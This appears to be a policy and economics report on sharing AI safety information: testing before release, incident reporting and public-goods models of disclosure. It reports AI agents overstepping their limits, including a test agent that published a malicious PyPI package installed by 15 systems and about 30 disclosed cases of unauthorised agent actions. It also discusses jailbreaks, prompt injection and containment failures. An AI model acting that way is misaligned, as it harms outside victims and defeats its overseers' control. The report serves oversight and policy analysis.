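# Sharing AI safety information: pre-deployment testing and incident reporting as public goods

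## What safety information is and who holds it

AI safety information is knowledge about how AI systems fail or cause harm and how to find and prevent such failures. It includes the results of tests that companies run before they release a model, weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and accounts of what went wrong in training or in use. Most of it originates inside frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Everyone else gets it only when a developer volunteers it, when a law compels disclosure, or when they test models and investigate failures themselves.

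Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed one such failure in the summer of 2026. It had been testing how well its AI agents could hack. (An agent is a model with access to software tools, so that it can carry out tasks and not only answer questions.) The instructions described an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet. One model placed a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install code for the language Python. A security vendor and 14 other systems installed it, according to the co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, who went through the year's cases in an opinion piece, TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

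Different people need different parts of that finding. The owners of the 15 systems need the package's name and the date to remove it and look for damage, and the people who run PyPI need the same details to take it down. A rival developer mainly needs the cause, because it probably runs similar tests, perhaps through the same contractor, and can check whether its own machines are really offline. A government wants to know what the model managed to do, since somebody may one day ask a model to do it on purpose. Businesses that run the same model as an agent want to know which permissions to withhold. One company can use the lesson without leaving less of it for the others, which is one of the two properties that define a public good in economics. The others also get the lesson without paying for the test.

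### The kinds of information

A test result is a finding about one model, such as how often it completes a simulated network attack or whether it gives useful help with a biological weapon. A test method consists of the tasks, the scoring, the tools that the testers gave the model and the state of its safeguards, all of which another tester would need to get the same finding. A good method still works after the developer releases its next model and the old results go out of date. A result also means little without its method, since a model may score badly because it lacks the ability or because it refused the task. Developers therefore often give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, said in May 2026.

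Developers hold relevant information before there is a model to test. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists what they could disclose ahead of a large training run: the expected dates, the computing power, a description of the data (such as whether it includes biological sequences), the capabilities they expect, the location and security of the data centre, and which outside bodies will test the model and for how many weeks. He argues that companies already know all this, so writing it down costs little compared with the run. They may prefer to keep some of it private, because rivals could use the dates and computing power to infer costs and release plans.

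The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry body through which several frontier developers exchange safety information. Its 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". A vulnerability is a flaw in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request so that the model drops its restrictions. A threat comes from someone trying to get into a model or manipulate it without permission, and threat information covers who they are, how they attack and what traces they leave. Capabilities of concern, the category that many test results belong to, are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

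It matters a great deal who receives information about a vulnerability, because a description that lets one company fix a flaw also lets others exploit it, at least until the fix is in place. For the security of training runs, Belfield proposes splitting the disclosure. The company would tell the public whether it judges its protection sufficient, and tell its home government what that protection consists of.

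Incident reporting requires a definition of which events count. In October 2026, NIST (the US national standards institute), NSA (the signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) proposed one in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" here means AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order directs federal agencies to use the term in official communications. The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromise limits that the operator set to define the task or to ensure human oversight. It can happen in development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

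A control incident is one caused by an AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident is one that targets a computer system. An agent that breaks into another company's network causes both, but one that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission may cause only a control incident.

Whether the agencies classify an event as a control incident depends largely on the word "uninstructed". If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them (a prompt injection), the agencies count the action as instructed, so they do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. Mitiga's co-founder calls this a blind spot, and for the victim it is one, since the damage is the same whoever gave the instructions. The PyPI case is also hard to classify. If the test instructions were to attack, the attack could be called instructed, but the agencies'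 own examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that a human introduced. Neither reading covers all AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also includes attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm or become an incident but did not. The agencies define it as an occurrence that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident without resulting in one. For example, if an agent found an open route to the internet and a monitor ended the run before the agent used it, nobody outside the company would notice. But the company would have found, without an incident, the same hole in its defences that a real incident would have exposed. The agencies' definition depends on whether an incident occurred, not whether harm did, so an agent that breaks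 out of its test environment and damages nothing has still caused an incident.

Near misses are also the kind of safety information that developers hold most exclusively. Outsiders have no damaged system to point to, and in practice the developer decides what was "reasonably foreseeable".

### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The FMF's brief of May 2026 sets them apart along four dimensions.

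| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight of safety and security | Containment and repair |
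| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators, oversight bodies | Internal teams, affected parties |

In the PyPI case, response would mean stopping the test runs and getting the package removed. Reporting would mean formally notifying a government body, if the event met that body's criteria. Sharing would mean telling other developers how test machines that everyone thought were offline ended up online. Sharing is usually voluntary and depends on trust. Reporting is usually required by a law, regulation or order, although a company can also report by choice.

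The FMF argues for keeping the three apart because companies will tell each other less about flaws if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report them. It adds that a reporting rule broad enough to catch every anomaly makes serious warnings hard to find among trivial ones, and that a duty to report does not by itself give anyone the staff to act on the reports. It concludes that voluntary channels generally suit near misses and other early warnings better than mandatory ones.

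These are sensible points, but they come from an association of the companies that would have to file the reports, and companies have some reason to keep near misses to themselves if they are allowed to. The three US agencies nonetheless took a similar position. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, their practices ask developers to meet their legal reporting duties first and then to voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to the government.

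The two schemes differ in how they treat people whose systems an agent has damaged. The FMF lists affected parties under response, as people the developer may work with to contain the problem. The agencies list them under reporting, alongside the government and the public, and recommend that developers notify them and give their security staff timelines and transcripts. The agencies' placement seems better. According to Mitiga's co-founder, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach involving the online portal of the country's public health insurance, and during that time containment at OpenAI's end did nothing for the Australians.

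### Who holds it

**Frontier developers** have the models, the test results, the records of what each agent did and the staff who can interpret them. In May 2026 the FMF listed six members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list leaves out xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and every Chinese developer. An outside victim has the log of the system that the agent entered, which the developer lacks, so reconstructing an incident can require both the developer's records and the victim's log.

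**CAISI**, since renamed **CAISSI**, is the testing centre at NIST, part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. NIST (2025) announced in June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign models. It has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director, and its officials have recently begun to report informally to a White House office, according to former officials in ABC News' *Staff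 at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

**UK AISI**, the British government's AI Security Institute, does similar work to CAISI with more money. ABC News puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can order a developer to do anything.

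**Independent evaluators** are companies and nonprofits, such as the American nonprofit METR, that test models or check a developer's own tests. They depend on developers for access to unreleased models, so Belfield wants developers to state in advance how much time and support outside testers will get.

Regulators can compel disclosure, while others have to ask for it. The European Union's AI Act requires documentation about models, and American companies must report certain cybersecurity incidents to CISA.

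**Database keepers** collect accounts of AI failures and make them searchable. The AI Incident Database, the best known, draws largely on press coverage, so it mostly contains accounts that were already public. Near misses inside a laboratory rarely become public.

### A short chronology

- **January 2024:** the US Commerce Department begins to require certain developers to report safety test results before they release a model.
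- **2024:** at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promise public transparency about their risk assessments, and fuller disclosure to "trusted actors" such as their home governments.
- **March 2025:** the FMF's members sign a voluntary agreement to exchange information about frontier risks.
- **May 2026:** CAISI announces agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release; OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiate the agreements they already had, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported.
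- **July to October 2026:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclose roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or evaluation, about half of which reached an outside party, by the count of Mitiga's co-founder.
- **September 2026:** six AI companies sign a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).
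- **October 2026:** NIST, NSA and CISA publish their ten voluntary practices for handling control incidents.

Only the January 2024 requirement was mandatory. It implemented President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president impose certain economic controls, such as requiring companies to prioritise defence contracts. It applied to developers whose models posed risks to national security. Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation. The Commerce Department declined to name the companies covered, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*, so outsiders could not tell who was complying.

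*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) described the order as rescinded by June 2025. The testing agreements of May 2026 partly replace it. They go further in one respect, because CAISI runs its own tests on the model, whereas under the order a company handed over its own results. But a company can decline to sign, and ABC News reported that by August 2026 Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

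## Why too little safety information is produced and shared

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. A private good, such as a loaf of bread, is both, and a public good is neither. A report on how safely a model performs is non-rival, because it would serve a thousand readers as well as one, but it is still excludable if CAISI leaves it unpublished and chooses who can see it.

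The two properties give four combinations. In each cell below, the first example comes from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, and the second applies the category to safety information.

| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: an oil reserve; an hour of a test engineer's time | Common good: fish in the ocean; the attention of officials who must read every report that anyone files |
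| **Not rival** | Club good: an academic journal; findings that FMF members tell only each other | Public good: a stable climate; a published test method |

Safety information is never rival, but its holder can withhold it. A newly discovered jailbreak is a club good whose only member is the company that found it. It remains a club good if the company tells four competitors, and becomes a public good only when someone publishes it. Even then, it may not meet the standard definition of a public good, which the economist James Buchanan called "highly restrictive" in *Pure and Impure Public Goods* because it requires that the good be equally available to everyone. A published test method is open to all, but a small software firm without the staff or computing power to run it gets little from it.

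Producers of safety information cannot easily recover its cost by selling it. Buyers cannot judge what a finding is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

### How much testing is worth its cost

Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of a public good a society should produce. He did so, as Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*, recounts, in just two and a half pages. With bread, each buyer compares the price of another loaf with what that loaf is worth to them, because nobody else will eat it. With a public good everyone uses the same unit, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to each person. Production should continue until that sum, for one more unit, has fallen to the cost of the unit:

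MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Each additional unit of safety information benefits many people, but a company that decides alone compares the cost of that unit only with the benefit to itself. It therefore produces too little information, or none.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that it costs 10 to test whether agents can escape from an isolated machine. The result is worth 4 to each of five developers and a combined 15 to outsiders (software maintainers, business customers, governments and the public). The test is worth 5 × 4 + 15 = 35 in all, but no developer runs it alone, because that developer would pay 10 for a result worth only 4 to it. If the five form a club and split the cost, each pays 2 and gets a result worth 4.

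| Arrangement | Net gain to developers | Gain to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, so nobody runs the test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A club pays and keeps the result | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A club pays and publishes the result | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The club also runs too few tests. Suppose each further test again costs 10 but is worth three quarters as much as the one before. The third is worth about 11 to the members and the fourth about 8, so they stop at three. If we include the benefit to outsiders, the fifth is worth about 11 and the sixth about 8, so the efficient number under Samuelson's condition is five. Because the club keeps its results private, outsiders lose the benefit of the three tests it runs, and two more tests are not run.

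If the club publishes the result, a developer can leave, pay nothing and still get its benefit of 4. Three developers could still fund the test at 3.33 each. Two would give up, because each would have to pay 5, more than it gains. Each of the three therefore has a reason to stay once the other two have committed. But every developer would rather be one of the two that pay nothing, and there may be no test while they wait for each other. A closed club avoids this by withholding the result from anyone who does not pay, so outsiders lose their benefit of 15.

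The outsiders' benefit of 15 exceeds the test's cost of 10, so together they could pay for the whole test. But there are many of them, and each receives only a small share of the 15. A government can act for them, which is the economic case for a public testing centre. The money then comes from taxes, which cause losses of their own, for example by discouraging work. For this reason, Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, states Samuelson's condition only for taxes that do not distort people's choices. A benefit of 35 against a cost of 10 leaves ample room for such losses, but real tests will not always have such a margin.

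*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also argues that exploratory AI safety research is probably undersupplied, for two reasons that reinforce each other. Much of the benefit spills over to competitors, as tends to happen with intangible assets such as algorithms, and the costs are fixed and upfront. In the example, a developer has to spend the 10 before anyone knows whether the test will find anything.

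*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it is not fully paid for the benefit its safety work creates further down the chain. This is a particular problem for safety information because the provider is usually the company that can test the underlying model with its safeguards removed.

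Demand for safety information may also fall once the information has made products safer. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models AI creators, users and commentators. Some commentators pay to investigate products, while others give random verdicts. When investigation is cheap and accurate enough, users follow its findings and creators switch to safe products. Users then stop checking and adopt everything, unsafe products return, and investigation becomes valuable again. If real users behave like this, outsiders would pay less for tests while most products are safe, even though testing still needs to continue then.

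### Sharing findings that already exist

Often the developer already has the finding, from a test or an incident, and has already spent the 10. The only remaining cost is that of telling others. Suppose each of the five club members makes one finding every round (a month, say), worth 4 to each of the other four. Disclosing it costs the member d, which covers staff time, the advantage it gives to rivals, the risk of a lawsuit, and the bad publicity if the finding leaks. When everyone shares, each member receives 4 × 4 = 16 a round and pays d.

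In a single round, each member does best by withholding, because it saves d and still receives the 16. If all five withhold, they receive nothing. Repetition can change that, because the others can exclude a member they catch withholding. Let q be the probability that they catch a withholding member in a given round. Let D be the weight a member gives to the next round compared with this one, so that at D = 0.9 a gain of 10 next round is worth 9 now.

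A member that always shares earns 16 − d every round. The stream of those earnings has a present value of

V = (16 − d) + D(16 − d) + D²(16 − d) + … = (16 − d) / (1 − D)

Withholding once saves d immediately. With probability q it also costs the member its place from the next round on, which is worth DV today. Sharing pays as long as the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

qDV ≥ d, which gives (16 − d)Dq ≥ d(1 − D)

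A member that plans to withhold in every round, until the others catch it, faces exactly the same condition. The detection rate that the club needs follows directly:

| Cost of disclosing (d) | Needed q at D = 0.9 | Needed q at D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6% | 23% |
| 8 | 11% | 100% |
| 12 | 33% | Not possible |

Companies that expect to deal with each other for years therefore need hardly any policing to share information that does them little harm, but they need much more to share embarrassing information. Near misses are the hard case, because admitting them may damage a company and hiding them is easy. Legal protection for those who report would lower d, and audits would raise q. Both measures can still fail if a company is impatient, because D falls if it expects to leave the group, or if it thinks the race to build the most capable AI will be over soon and the other members' goodwill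 will then be worth little.

The condition is also somewhat too optimistic, because it assumes that the others carry out their threat to exclude an offender. If they do, each of them loses the 4 a round that it got from that member's findings. If the offender is the largest developer, which has the most information to share, they may well decide not to exclude it.

The condition does not include the value of findings to outsiders. If each finding is worth 15 to them, as the test was, a club whose five members share everything with each other still denies outsiders 5 × 15 = 75 every round. Publishing a finding would be worthwhile for society even if it cost the discloser up to 15 more than telling only the club. But a member has no reason to bear even an extra cost of 1, because the other members already have the finding and would not punish a member for failing to publish, and outsiders mostly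 have nothing to withhold in return.

### Whose contribution counts

In the exchange just described, each finding adds to the rest. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally assumed this of all public goods, and that there are other possibilities. The amount that everyone gets may be the smallest individual contribution (the weakest-link rule) or the largest (the best-shot rule). Suppose that five developers put in efforts of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5:

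| Rule | Amount available to all | Whose extra effort increases it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 15 | Anyone's | A record of incidents |
| Best shot | 5 | The strongest contributor's | A shared test suite |
| Weakest link | 1 | The weakest contributor's | Containment of agents |

Every report adds to an incident record, but one missing report makes the record only a little worse, so each company can tell itself that withholding its own reports hardly matters.

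A test suite is closer to a best-shot public good. Once somebody has built a good one, everyone can use it, and several mediocre ones add little. It therefore makes sense to concentrate money on the most capable builders, but the temptation to wait for someone else to build it is strong. The fit is imperfect because a second, independent suite can expose errors in the first. Blomquist and colleagues classify standards for safety assessment as an aggregate effort, which needs contributions from many parties. The two classifications are compatible, because one team can write a good test but a standard works only if most developers adopt it. Blomquist and colleagues warn that without wide adoption, development may move to places with looser rules.

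Containment means keeping agents inside the limits their operator has set. If four developers seal their test machines but a fifth leaves its machines connected to the internet, PyPI is still at risk. The weakest-link rule is an exaggeration here too, because five leaks do more damage than one. But it does imply that the developer with the worst containment most needs to hear about containment failures. That developer may be outside the club, as xAI and the Chinese companies are outside the FMF. The threat of expulsion for withholding findings holds the exchange together, but expelling a member could cut off the company whose ignorance is most dangerous to everyone else. A club might do better to deny offenders other benefits and keep sending them containment warnings.

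Experiments support the difference in incentives. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tried to explain why people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts. They expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule, where a contributor who holds back lowers the total for everyone, including itself, and the most under best shot. Their subjects, who made their choices in sequence, behaved as expected under all three rules. If that carries over to companies, a test suite needs outside funding more than containment does. But unlike the experimental subjects, a developer with poor containment may bear little of the harm it causes, and then it has much less reason to improve.

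### When shared findings replace a company's own spending

Computer security is the closest precedent. In 1998 the US government began encouraging industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which companies tell each other about attacks and defences. Economists then asked how this would affect the companies' own spending on security.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security, aiming to minimise the total of that spending and their expected loss from a breach. When one firm shares information, part of its spending also protects the other. In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared information protects the recipient as much as a dollar of its own spending. If each firm would spend $9 without sharing, and each shares half of what it learns, both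 cut their spending to $6. Each also receives $3 worth of information from the other, so it is just as secure as before at two thirds of the cost.

When what a firm gets from its partner is an imperfect substitute for its own spending, sharing can make the firm more or less secure. In one example, the probability of a breach is 1 / [(x + 1)(y + 1)], where x is the firm's own spending and y is what it gets from its partner. With 100 at stake, a firm on its own spends 9 and runs a 10% risk of a breach. If it receives 3 from its partner, it spends only 4 and its risk falls to 5%. In another example, with a different formula, spending falls from 1.70 to 1.56 and the risk rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more on spending than it loses from the added risk. When sharing is enforced, total costs always fall, but each firm free rides on the other,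 and a little more spending by either would make the two better off overall.

Gordon and colleagues find that if the firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for both to share nothing. This happens even though disclosure itself costs nothing in their model, because when a firm shares more, its partner cuts its own spending and then has less to share in return. This obstacle would remain even if legal protection reduced d to zero. However, their model covers only a single round, so it leaves out the threat of exclusion, which can sustain an exchange among companies that meet repeatedly.

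One proposal would charge each member of an information-sharing scheme for the breach losses that the other members actually suffer and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected under the best possible arrangement. Each member would then gain as much from the others' safety as from its own, and under that arrangement the charge and subsidy would cancel out on average. But the organisation running the scheme would have to know every member's possible losses and how each member's risk changes with its spending, and no AI body has anything close to that knowledge.

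They also cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. These results fit the model, though they describe the evidence on sharing as largely anecdotal.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful result by including customers in its model. Two competing firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Sharing exposes a firm to leaks about its breaches, but it also makes customers more confident in both firms' products. Sharing and investment are complements, so when one firm does more of either, the other does more of both. Firms share more when their products compete more closely, because higher demand relieves the pressure to cut prices. Both also share more if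 one commits first than if they decide at the same time.

The hopeful result depends on how customers respond to sharing. If sharing lowers demand for the other firm's product instead of raising it, neither firm shares anything. Sharing is also less attractive if it reduces the rival's cost per unit sold, because the rival can then undercut the firm that shared.

The model that suits AI probably depends on the type of information. A description of a jailbreak saves other developers the search for it, so it replaces their spending. A test method is more likely to increase their spending, since each developer still has to run the test on its own model and now has a better test to run. It is harder to say whether customers will reward developers for exchanging information. A bank that wants to give an agent access to its accounts might prefer a supplier that learns from competitors' failures,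 or the list of failures might put it off.

Spending less on testing can also be a gain when it avoids duplication. If the test in the earlier example were worth 12 to each developer, then without sharing all five would run it and spend 50 in total to learn the same thing. Sharing one developer's results would save 40.

Gal-Or and Ghose find that, even in the favourable case, an alliance that maximises the industry's joint profit shares more than separate firms would, but less than is best for society. This is because it counts the benefits its members provide each other but ignores part of the benefit to consumers. The shortfall is like the missing 15, except that the outsiders here are customers. They therefore recommend that governments encourage firms to coordinate on security while preventing them from fixing prices.

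### Can information make a race worse?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a case in which information makes everyone less safe, unlike the findings discussed so far, which helped whoever received them. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

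Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for two teams when μ is 1.5:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When both teams' capabilities are common knowledge, the leader takes risks if the other team is close behind. Teams that know no capabilities, not even their own, have neither of these reasons to take risks, so ignorance is always the safest state in this model. But companies that publish benchmark scores can hardly remain ignorant, so the practical comparison is between private and common knowledge. Which is safer depends on the level of enmity. In this example, common knowledge is slightly safer at the lower level and slightly more dangerous at the higher one.

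More important, the information in the model concerns who is ahead. The model leaves out information that lets a rival become safer without slowing down, such as an explanation of how supposedly offline test machines ended up online. The objection therefore applies mainly to information that also reveals capability, such as high scores on a hacking test or the dates and computing power of a coming training run, both of which are on Belfield's list of possible disclosures.

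Some safety research also makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues note that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can improve oversight but also help to build riskier applications. They regard testing protocols, monitoring tools and incident response procedures as easier to separate from capability. Most of what companies would share about incidents is of this kind.

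Later work also weakens the case for secrecy about capabilities. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out any agreement to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In the model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This is plausible because a company will hesitate to hold back if it cannot tell whether its rival is doing the same. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) likewise treats joint safety research as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. The arguments on both sides are theoretical, so a cautious arrangement would share causes and fixes with rivals but give capability scores to a government tester first, at least until the developers have an agreement that the scores could help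 verify.

Publishing safety information also informs attackers. The 15 in the worked example therefore has to be a net figure, after subtracting any harm the published result enables, and for some findings the net figure is negative. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some contests between an attacker and a defender, information would help the defender if only the defender received it, but cannot help if both do. The paper also constructs a contest in which partial publication succeeds where full publication fails. In that contest, the public message identifies two of four possible situations and leaves the other two indistinguishable. A developer does something similar when it announces that a class of jailbreak exists and how to block it, without publishing the jailbreak's wording.

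However, secrecy may protect less than it used to. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) starts from the older economics of software flaws, in which publishing an update protects only the users who install it but also shows attackers where to look. As AI makes the search for flaws nearly free, attackers find them with or without an announcement. Defenders then have an advantage only while they have a newer model than attackers. If that is right, withholding a software flaw found by AI gains little time, and the software's maintainers need to know at once. The argument is weaker for findings that attackers cannot reproduce cheaply, such as the results of a long laboratory study of biological risks.

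### Whether a public good is everyone's responsibility

Blomquist and colleagues object to the term "public good" itself. People often hold the leading developers and their governments responsible for AI safety, and rightly so, because those parties have the power to act. Calling safety a global public good could obscure that responsibility by suggesting that everyone shares it. They add that the label might discourage companies from investing in safety if others expect them to bear the costs and give away the results.

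The worry is politically reasonable, but it does not follow from the economics. Samuelson's condition determines how many tests are worth running but leaves open who should pay for them. A test is equally worthwhile whether the five developers pay 2 each or the developer whose model is tested pays the full 10. A good reason to charge that developer is that its model creates the risk. A chemical plant's measurements of its discharges into a river are useful to everyone downstream, yet few people would conclude that the towns there should pay for them.

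The term can still mislead in practice. A government that acts for the outsiders will pay the full cost of the test, because the test costs 10 and the outsiders gain 15. The developers, including the company whose model made the test necessary, then get results worth 20 to them for free.

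## Testing models before release

The US and UK governments, through CAISI and UK AISI, already pay to test frontier models on behalf of people outside the companies that develop them. These tests usually happen with the developer's agreement. The developer receives the findings first, and everyone else depends on what the testers publish and what the developer fixes.

### How a government test works

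A test starts with an agreement, which in the United States is a memorandum of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, but the government did not publish the full text. In *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, Haven (2024) pointed out that the announcement also did not say which findings would require action or what would happen to a company that ignored such a finding.

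The developer then gives testers access, often to several versions of the same model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a range from unprotected models to fully protected ones. Testers can use the unprotected versions to see what the model can do, and the protected ones to see how hard it is for an attacker to get at those abilities. Anthropic also gave them design documents, a list of known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. A real attacker would have none of this, so government testers can find weaknesses in weeks that an attacker might need much longer to find.

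The agreements that CAISI announced in May 2026 allow testing in classified environments, where tasks can draw on knowledge that the government would not publish. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts, gives feedback.

Next, the testers choose their tasks. To measure hacking ability, UK AISI uses short exercises that require the model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag", and longer ones on a cyber range, a simulated network with many machines. To measure safeguards, testers look for jailbreaks as an attacker would. With agents, they also need to read the record of every step. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that checking the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way, even in a task as simple as booking a flight (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026).

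The testers report what they find, the developer changes something, and the testers try again. UK AISI and OpenAI repeated this cycle from May to August 2025, meeting about once a week. Anthropic kept daily contact with its government testers during the most important phases.

Publication is the last step, and it does not always happen. UK AISI has published a general report that draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models, but within a few months it had stopped publishing its reports. An unpublished evaluation is a club good, because only the developer and the government can use it.

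### Repairs that followed a test

The best documented repairs date from 2025. That July, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further work it developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

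Every user of the product benefited from that repair without knowing about the test. However, although early access had helped CAISI understand the system, it found the flaws after the release, when customers were already using the flawed version.

UK AISI began its work on biological misuse before ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 were released, and it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the products' configuration, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its classifiers. By the end of the work, UK AISI considered the safeguards much stronger, because developing a universal jailbreak now required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. At Anthropic, both institutes tested successive versions of the classifiers, some before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One jailbreak they found led Anthropic to restructure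 its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves and had an interest in describing problems they had solved. NIST (2025) and AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirm that the work took place, but both refer readers to the companies' posts for the details. Even UK AISI's favourable opinion of OpenAI's safeguards appears in OpenAI's post. The companies probably did not invent the repairs, since the agencies could have contradicted them. It is more plausible that they left something out, such as a weakness they decided not to fix, and outsiders could not detect the omission.

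Critics of voluntary testing often object that a developer may be able to edit or delay the results. The text of the 2024 agreements was not public, so readers could not check whether the developers had that right. A simple remedy would be to publish the clauses that cover the release of results, since they contain no secrets about the models.

### What the American programme provides

The first agreements gave NIST access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. NIST also planned to work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined, and CAISI adapted the two older agreements to the Trump administration's AI policy. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part. This slightly overstates participation, because Meta and Amazon, both members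 of the FMF, were not among the five.

Microsoft already tests its own models, but its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that CAISI adds technical, scientific and national security expertise (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). In the same article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that CAISI had far less staff and computing power for rigorous testing than the companies.

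The Next Web reported that a draft executive order would have set up a stricter system, with a mandatory 90-day review before release and formal authority for the government to evaluate frontier models. President Trump rejected the draft on 21 May because he feared it would weaken America's lead in AI. On 2 June he signed a narrower order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

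The order creates a voluntary review with three steps:

1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models".
2. A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", for example companies that run critical infrastructure.
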